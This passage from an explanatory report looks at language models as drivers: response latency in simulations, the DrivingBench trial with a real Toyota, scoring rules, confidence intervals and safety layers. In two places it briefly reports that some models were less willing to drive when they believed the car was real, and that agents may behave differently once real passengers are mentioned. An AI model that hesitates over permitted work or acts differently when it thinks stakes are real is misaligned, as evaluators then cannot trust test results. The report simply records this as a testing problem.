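Most of the extra collisions happened while the agent was waiting for the model's next answer. Collisions while the agent was moving also nearly doubled, which fits the idea that the chosen moves no longer suited the scene. However, the instructions also differed slightly. When traffic did not wait, they encouraged shorter moves, which meant more decisions and more waiting.

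The ranking of the models changed too. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions when traffic waited for an answer, but Fable had the fewest when traffic kept moving. Grok went from relatively few collisions to the most of any model. Someone who chooses a model based on a paused test may therefore choose the wrong one for a task where time matters.

When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort above the default, collisions during movements fell from 6.4 to 5.9 per journey, but collisions during decisions rose from 34.3 to 56.1. At its higher setting, Fable advanced 1.88 metres per decision instead of 1.69, but its response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds.

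These figures don't translate directly into crash rates for cars. The agent moved at walking pace in short steps, and many of its collisions were recoverable contacts with pedestrians. A car that keeps moving at 50 km/h while the model computes its answer is in more danger than an agent standing on a pavement.

### Ways to reduce the delay or work around it

The simplest remedy for the delay is a smaller model or a shorter answer. GPT-5.4 mini answered in 0.97 seconds, close to the reaction time assumed for the human driver in the earlier stopping-distance example. But answering quickly is not enough to drive well, since Llama-3.2-3B answered in 0.28 seconds and still averaged under 10 km/h on a motorway.

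Developers can also have the model do its reasoning before the drive. In *ADRD*, o3-mini wrote driving rules as a computer program, tested them in the simulator and revised them after crashes. The finished program chose each command in less than a millionth of a second. On the easiest road, it drove for an average of 25 seconds before a crash or the end of the run, compared with 23 for DiLu. On the hardest, it averaged 13.6 seconds, compared with 10.1. But because the model doesn't run during the drive, it can't interpret a scene that the rules don't cover.

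The model can also start early, as in *Thinking While Driving* (2025), a system for choosing routes in which the model begins to reason about the next junction while the vehicle is still on its way there. At 50 km/h, a junction 100 metres ahead gives the model about 7 seconds. Starting early works well for deciding which road to take, because the roads will still be there on arrival, but less well for deciding whether to pull out, because the gap in the traffic may have closed.

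Qiu and Schotten had the model choose a plan covering several seconds and attach conditions to it. For example, a plan might remain valid only while the gap ahead is at least 12 metres, and end if the time to collision drops below 2 seconds. Software checks the conditions at every step, and if one fails, it switches to a fallback action and requests a new plan.

GPT-5.4 mini took about 4 seconds in total to choose a plan and then a command, so a one-second plan ran out 3 seconds before the next was ready, while a four-second plan lasted just long enough. With twelve-second plans, average speed fell from 73 to 50 km/h, apparently because the checks kept replacing outdated plans with cautious driving. No car crashed with any plan length, so the test can't show which length is safest.

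A longer plan does not help the model detect a new hazard sooner. If a car cuts in one second after the model has chosen a four-second plan, only the checks can respond in time.

Many designs put a fast controller between the model and the car. In *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (2026), the language model reads a text description of the road layout and writes a driving style and a short plan such as "left, keep, right". Faster software turns the plan into a path. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026), the model updates a set of rules every 1.5 seconds in the background, and a separate program applies them ten times a second. If an update is faulty, the program keeps the previous rules. The 1.5 seconds are simulated time, so the test doesn't show whether the model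 could keep up on a real road.

The fast controller can also reduce calls to the model. DualAD used its language model to slow the car when it detected danger. *ASSCG* (2026) queries the model only when its advice seems likely to help, then reuses that advice. On difficult nuPlan scenes, this approach raised the overall score by 2.28 points to 67.28 with fewer queries.

Training can help as well. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on journeys with a three-second delay. The trained model had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres of progress, compared with 17.8 for the same model given only instructions. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) proposes starting such training in a slow world and gradually speeding that world up.

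These remedies limit the language model to slower decisions. If other software has to handle anything that happens within a second or two, the model can still choose a lane, set a cautious speed near a school or interpret a burning vehicle 200 metres ahead. Some of the rare events that first drew researchers to language models give that much warning, but a child running into the road does not, so the other software has to prevent that collision.

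### An informal slalom

In 2026, the developer James Miles informally tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a simple browser game that kept running while the models generated their answers. The models had to weave a car, seen from above, between cones. They received screenshots and controlled the throttle, brake and steering through key presses. The instructions warned them about the delay and advised them to move in short bursts and brake after each one.

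Claude Haiku and GPT 5.4 mini accelerated at the start and ran over all the cones. Claude Opus and Sonnet kept turning off the track. GPT 5.4 was the most careful and made many small movements, but then hit a cone it had judged to be at a safe distance. It also tended to brake before a long analysis, whereas the Claude models did not account for the time that passed.

Miles reported no scores or number of attempts, so we can't rank the models from his trial. The models had trouble telling which way the car was pointing, and he added a compass to the screen to help. Some of the crashes may therefore have had little to do with delay.

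### A real Toyota in a car park

In the nearest real-world check, from September 2026, *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let four general-purpose models drive a 2022 Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre cone course in an empty car park. The course had one left turn, two right turns and a finishing area marked by blue cones. A person sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake.

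The models received images from two forward-facing cameras, along with the car's speed and steering position. Each command set a direction, an amount of steering, a speed of up to 3.5 m/s and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. Driver-assistance software carried it out. The car kept moving until the command expired or the model replaced it, and then it braked.

An earlier version asked the models to draw a path for the car to follow. In one practice run, the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the software rejected a valid turn because the car's position no longer matched the start of the path. The final version instead showed the models the delay by giving them the time of each response and the age of each image.

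Some models were less willing to drive when they believed the car was real, but all four drove in the final test. Each had up to three attempts in a single conversation and reflected on its mistakes after each failure. The table shows how far along the course each model got. The last column shows how far a car travelling at 50 km/h would go in the model's median time per command.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median time per command | Distance at 50 km/h |
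|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | – | 4.9 s | 68 m |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s | 308 m |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s | 174 m |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s | 75 m |

Astra's successful run covered 134.7 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds, an average of about 1.5 km/h including stops. It reached the finishing area after 4 minutes and 44 seconds. Ramabadran and colleagues estimate that a person would need well under a minute. The other ten attempts ended when the human driver braked, and there were no collisions.

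Eight of those ten failed attempts ended at the first turn. The models could see the cones but misjudged which side of a diagonal line the lane was on. Sol wrongly assumed that the cones' colours marked the left and right edges. The other two attempts ended at a later right turn, where Astra straightened up and accelerated too early and Fable steered too gently.

Delay made these mistakes harder to correct. The car typically travelled about 4 metres between the last image Astra received and the start of its next command. In Grok's second attempt, 17 seconds passed and the car rolled 7.4 metres before the last command. Fable never replaced a command while it was still running, so the car repeatedly stopped and waited. In one attempt, the car was moving only 15% of the time.

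Stopping avoided driving blind, but it made turning harder. The steering motor worked only when the car was rolling, so the wheel took about 4 seconds to complete most of a turn from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving. The car also couldn't turn tightly, which left little room to recover from a late decision. The instructions understated how sharply it turned, giving about 60 seconds for a quarter-turn at full steering and 1 m/s, when 25 would have been closer.

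The models often identified their mistakes correctly but did not always change how they drove. After its second attempt, Grok planned to send each command before the previous one ran out, but in the third, every new command arrived after the car had stopped. Astra did change its driving after concluding that it should move more slowly near bends. On its second attempt, it kept its speed between 0.5 and 0.8 m/s and checked the cameras 33 times instead of 13.

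DrivingBench had no traffic and did not describe the scene in text, so it tested something different from the text-based simulations. Most of the failures came from misreading the cones, which an accurate scene description would have prevented. But the cones never moved, so an old image still showed where they were, and the model only had to allow for its own car's movement. In traffic, it would also have to work out where other road users had moved since the image was taken.

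## How much can a test score say about reliability?

DrivingBench scored each attempt by how far the car got, while most of the text-based simulations count the drives that end without a collision. Both kinds of score depend on which outcomes the researchers chose to count and how many drives they ran. A model could reach a 94% success rate by driving well, by driving very slowly or by luck.

### What one scoring rule rewards

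Ferrag and colleagues, who produced the AgentDrive exam questions, also published a rule for scoring whole drives. They had language models generate some 300,000 traffic scenarios, ran them in highway-env and used software to label each drive. The software works down a list of labels and applies the first one that fits.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | The car collides, crosses the stop line on red, or has a time to collision below 0.5 seconds at any moment |
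| Safe goal | The car stopped before the line on red and crossed on green |
| Safe stop | The car stopped before the line on red and did not cross on green |
| Inefficient | Anything else |

If the ego vehicle arrives at a green light and crosses at the speed limit with nobody nearby, the rule labels the drive inefficient, even though the vehicle could not legally have crossed faster. Nothing unsafe happened, but neither "safe" label fits because the vehicle never stopped on red. A drive gets the same label if the vehicle slows early and reaches the line just as the light turns green, or if it travels without incident on a motorway with no traffic light.

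The limit of 0.5 seconds is also lenient. If the ego vehicle is 6 metres behind another car and closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 0.6 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 8.3 metres to remove that difference in speed, so the ego vehicle will hit the other car unless it swerves or the other driver speeds up. In either case, the drive isn't labelled "unsafe". Ferrag and colleagues also define a near miss as a time to collision below 1 second, but none of the four labels uses it. Their time to collision covers only the vehicle ahead, so cutting in front of someone doesn't count either.

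The table compares this rule with a score that counts only collisions.

| What the car does | Collisions only | AgentDrive's label |
|---|---|---|
| Meets a green light and crosses cleanly | Success | Inefficient |
| Stops on red, then crosses on green | Success | Safe goal |
| Stops on red and never sets off again | Success | Safe stop |
| Stops on red, crosses on green, then cuts in and makes the driver behind brake hard | Success | Safe goal |
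| Runs a red light on an empty road | Success | Unsafe |

The score also depends on how much driving each label covers. When Ferrag and colleagues labelled short segments of driving, "safe goal" was the most common result, with more than five million segments. When they labelled whole drives, the results were spread more evenly. One dangerous moment makes a whole drive unsafe but may make only one of its many segments unsafe, so the same driving can score much better when it is divided into smaller pieces.

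Ferrag and colleagues tested 50 language models only on answering questions and did not use these labels to grade them. The labels are meant mainly as training data and for sorting scenarios. But a ranking of driving agents based on them would favor a car for encountering red lights.

### Why one number is not enough

A driver can usually improve one measure of driving by doing worse on another. Waiting at the stop line avoids collisions but makes no progress, and running red lights saves time but breaks the law.

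Studies therefore need to report collisions, rule violations and progress together with the effect on other road users, which is the measure most often missing. A simulator could measure this effect by counting how often the ego vehicle forced another vehicle to brake hard or swerve.

Combining the measures into one score hides these trade-offs. On the CARLA Leaderboard, where running a stop sign multiplies the score by 0.8, an agent that finishes its route but runs one stop sign gets 80 points out of 100. An agent that obeys every sign but gets stuck four-fifths of the way along also gets 80, although its failure is less likely to injure someone.

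Even in a study with careful measures, a collision rate doesn't show whether every drive was finished. In the merging study by Mohammad and colleagues, o3 had no collisions in 110 merges, a rate of 0%, but the analysis of who went first covers only 109. The researchers excluded collisions and unfinished runs from that analysis, so one of o3's merges apparently never finished.

### What 94 clean drives in 100 can show

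Anvar and colleagues found that Gemma succeeded in 94% of 100 drives on the simplified highway, driving at close to the lowest possible speed. Another 100 drives in similar traffic would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one.

One common version, the Wilson interval, includes every true rate p for which the observed share is no further from p than

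1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where n is the number of drives. For 94 clean drives in 100, the interval runs from 87.5% to about 97%. The true crash rate could therefore be as low as 3 in 100 drives or as high as 12.

Even a perfect score leaves the true failure rate uncertain. In the same study, a conventional program that had trained on Gemma's scores for 20,000 steps completed all 100 of its highway drives. If a driver crashes in a share p of drives, the chance of 100 drives without a crash is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 3%. So the program could still have a true crash rate as high as about 3%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 ÷ n after n drives without a failure.

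The same methods give these ranges for several results from earlier tests:

| Test | Result | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 at the LimSim++ intersection | 9 of 10 runs succeeded | 60% to 98% |
| Gemma3-12B on the simplified highway | 94 of 100 drives without a collision | 87.5% to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro merging with a copy of itself | 82 of 110 merges without a collision | 66% to 82% |
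| o3 merging with a copy of itself | 110 of 110 merges without a collision | At least 97.3% |

People crashed in 2.8% of the same merges. A driver with that crash rate would have about a 4% chance of completing 110 merges without a collision, so o3's perfect record is barely enough to suggest that it crashes less often than people do. Gemini's record is much more conclusive, because even the highest success rate in its range is far below the human success rate.

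These intervals account only for random variation among similar drives. Mohammad and colleagues repeated 11 starting positions ten times each, so their results provide little evidence about other starting positions. Anvar and colleagues gave every driver the same 100 traffic scenes, which makes the comparison between drivers fairer but doesn't make the scenes more realistic. They also trained their baseline program from a single random starting point, so its interval doesn't account for how much better or worse the driver from another training run might have been.

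A success rate per drive also does not show how short the drives are. On the ordinary simulated highway, Gemma crashed in 9 of 100 drives. If each drive had the simulator's default length of 40 seconds, those nine crashes happened in at most 67 minutes of driving.

### Forty questions or two thousand?

The same arithmetic applies to exams. AgentDrive's scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 questions per style, but the caption to its results table gives the sample as 2,000. If that means 2,000 questions divided equally among the five styles, each style would have 400 and the scores would move in steps of 0.25 points. The 2,000 may instead be the number of answers per style, since 50 models answering 40 questions each would give that total.

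ChatGPT 4o's score of 55% on physics questions would then mean 22 correct answers out of 40, with an interval from 40% to 69%. With 400 questions, the interval would be only 50% to 60%. Qwen3 235B's top physics score of 67.5% has an interval from 52% to 80%, which overlaps heavily with ChatGPT 4o's, so the test results aren't enough to tell which model is better at physics. Even the 100% score on policy questions is compatible with a true error rate of about 7%.

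### How many miles would be enough?

Traffic deaths are so rare per mile that a test of a few hundred drives provides almost no evidence about them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to provide useful evidence. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

They started with the most favourable case, in which nobody dies during the test. The formula is the one for 100 clean drives, with miles in place of drives. To be 95% confident that the death rate is no higher than the benchmark, the cars would need

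ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If their true death rate is 20% below the human one, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the cars are only 5% better, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Less severe outcomes are easier to study because they happen more often. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles are enough in the favourable case where there are no failures.

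Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it does not give a separate death rate.

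For those two outcomes combined, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its percentages imply three such crashes instead of about 58. With statistical uncertainty, a count of three could reflect a true rate of about one to nine, still far below 58. Waymo could show this with far fewer than 11 billion miles because serious injuries are more common than deaths and the difference is much larger than 20%.

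The company also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, but that overall percentage doesn't show how much the reduction varied by type of crash. It was 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for rear-end crashes.

Waymo publishes these figures itself and has an interest in them, but the counts come from crash reports it must file with the federal regulator, and other researchers can download the data. The human figures are less certain. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for missing reports. It also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed out that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

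None of this evidence transfers to a language model that reads scene descriptions, because Waymo's record comes from a particular combination of sensors, networks and checks. The record is useful here as a measure of scale. At one decision per second and 25 miles per hour, a language-model agent would have to make about 40 billion decisions to cover 275 million miles. A simulator could run many of those drives at once, but the result would apply to real roads only if the simulator matched real traffic in how often hazards occur and how road users behave.

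Human learners get a licence after much less driving. RAND, the research organisation that published Kalra and Paddock's work, said in testimony on self-driving cars that a road test like theirs could show whether a car has basic driving skills, but not how safely it performs. An examiner can reasonably assume that a person who gives way to one cyclist will recognise the next one, but that assumption needs testing for a language model.

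### Right once or right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured how often models that can solve an easy problem fail to do so consistently. They wrote 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that share a task but differ in details such as the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture.

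The researchers asked each model every question six times. From these answers they estimated the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. This is a strict standard. A model that answers a question correctly five times in six scores 83% for a single try, but its chance of four correct answers out of four is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four of its six answers leave out the wrong one.

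| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The five best of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Their mistakes clustered on particular questions. If the mistakes had been scattered at random, the average would have been about 60% instead of 86%. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, while the other three versions caused few problems.

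Clustering is good for the average but a problem for driving, because a model that misreads a certain kind of junction may do so every time, and so may every car that runs it. Testing the model on a thousand junctions of other kinds won't reveal this. Across the models, about half of the shortfall in the stricter score came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries. The rest came from questions it sometimes got right, which a tester could discover by running the same scene again.

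*Humanity's First Exam* does not test driving. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates do not apply to everyday questions. Of the mistakes, 73% were errors in interpreting images, which an agent that reads text would avoid. On text-only groups, the nine best models were fully consistent in 83% to 97% of cases. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on one try, but the researchers did not test them repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

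Two of the findings still matter for driving. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that made this one different. Unusual traffic scenes often differ from ordinary ones by a single detail. Consistency also took extra reasoning. Gemini 4 Carbon was right all 16 times in 63% of groups when it reasoned briefly and in 80.5% when it reasoned at length, but the longer setting used about 6,600 tokens per answer instead of 29, which may take too long in a moving car. GPT-6.2 Astra needed only about 200 tokens per answer for its top score, so the trade-off is less severe for some models.

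### Repeating a drive and rewording the prompt

Few driving studies check consistency this thoroughly. Mohammad and colleagues come closest. They repeated every starting position ten times and tested versions of the prompt with one part removed. Gemini's collision rate was 25.5% with the original prompt and ranged from 14.5% to 38.2% depending on which part was removed. The study reports 55 merges for each of these versions, so the difference between the lowest and highest rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between either of them and the original rate could be.

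They also kept the models' temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each answer, at 1.0, and they warn that another setting could change the collision rate. Ferrag and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. Repeating a question at that setting would reveal little, although rewording it might still be informative.

Other studies have found inconsistency incidentally. On Qi and Guan's ring road, copies of one model in similar positions sometimes made opposite choices. Before the DrivingBench trials, some models became less willing to drive when they believed the car was real. This is a particular problem for simulator tests, because an agent may behave differently once its prompt mentions real passengers.

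A proper test would run each scene several times, then reword the description and change details that should not matter, such as the order in which the vehicles are listed. It would also change details that should matter, such as the size of a gap in traffic. At the junction with the stop sign, the ego vehicle needed a gap of at least 57 metres to cross the far lane. A model should therefore cross when the gap is 80 metres and wait when it is 40, however the text describes the scene. A model that always waits would be perfectly consistent but would get one scene in each such pair wrong.

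### Can a safety layer make up for an unreliable model?

Rather than trust the language model alone, a developer can add a safety layer that checks each command and replaces the dangerous ones. Anvar and colleagues argue that a model's decisions need verification and control. They went further than a safety layer and used the language model only while training their hybrid agents.

A language model can be combined with a safety layer that handles sudden dangers. The argument for this is that the model can then be slow and occasionally wrong but still be useful in rare situations that require general knowledge, such as interpreting a police officer's gesture.

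Models are also improving fast. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which both drove the Toyota in the car park, were fully consistent on 83% and 50% of Kelly and colleagues' groups. Their successors reached 92% and 74%. Most driving scores in the earlier tests come from much weaker models.

A safety layer could also make the proof easier. Suppose the model picks a dangerous command once in 1,000 decisions and the safety layer misses one in 1,000 of those. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, a dangerous command gets through once in a million decisions, or about once in 278 hours at one decision per second. By the rule of thumb, the layer would have to catch about 3,000 dangerous commands without a miss to show that it misses no more than one in 1,000, and a simulator can easily produce that many.

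The model and the safety layer often rely on the same description of the scene, so their errors may not be unrelated, as this calculation assumes. If the description leaves out a pedestrian, nothing in it would lead the model to brake or the safety layer to intervene. Suppose the layer misses one in ten of the model's dangerous commands because both fail in the same kinds of scene. A dangerous command then gets through about every three hours. The 3,000 test cases must therefore come from scenes in which the model makes mistakes, which are the scenes testers know least about. Using a second language model as the safety layer could make shared failures more likely, since different models in *Humanity's First Exam* tended to fail on the same questions.

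Tests also need to show that the layer does not intervene too often, because replacing a harmless command with hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. A layer that predicts collisions can miss other dangers. If the lanes around a burning vehicle are clear of obstacles, it would not stop the car from driving past the flames.

Even if the whole system proves safe, the language model may have contributed little to that safety. In the simulated merges that also tested Jev, GPT-6 Luna had the lowest collision rate when software predicted the consequences of each command, yet it was fully consistent on barely a quarter of the groups in *Humanity's First Exam*. The two tests measure different things, but the contrast suggests that a low collision rate reflects the software around the model more than the model itself.

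Researchers could separate the language model's contribution from the safety layer's by running the same safety layer with three drivers: the language model, an ordinary planning program, and a dummy that always answers "keep going". If the dummy has as few collisions as the language model, the safety layer is preventing the crashes. The language model would then be worth using only if it made better progress or handled odd scenes that the ordinary planner cannot. Without such a comparison, a good score for the combined system is not evidence that the language model can drive.

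Waymo uses its crash record to check its safety claims after release. Before it releases a version of its software, it has to argue in a safety case that the version is safe enough. A safety case is a structured document that explains the system, how it was tested and the results. A developer who relies on a safety layer would need the same kind of argument for the layer, including the conditions in which the layer stops working.

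### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a success

A text test can show convincingly that an agent fails. Gemini crashed in about a quarter of its merges, and neither bad cameras nor slow answers caused those crashes. Real traffic would add both problems. A developer would have to fix the crashes before using that version of Gemini with that prompt.

However, the finding applies to the whole set-up, not just the model. Gemini crashed far less often with some versions of the prompt than with others, and a confusing menu of options may explain some of Qwen's and Gemma's odd choices on the highway. Before attributing a failure to the model, researchers need to reproduce it with clearer wording and a fuller scene description.

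If a model completes a hundred simulated drives without a crash, its crash rate is probably below 3% in similar scenes, when it has perfect information and the traffic is paused until it answers. This doesn't show that the model would be safe on a real road, where a crash rate of 3% per trip would be intolerable. More crash-free drives would lower the 3% limit, but the result would still apply only under those simulated conditions.

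A language model's safety record also does not carry over to the model that replaces it, and companies replace their models every few months. Kalra and Paddock point out that as self-driving cars improve, verifying each change in their performance takes many millions of miles of driving.
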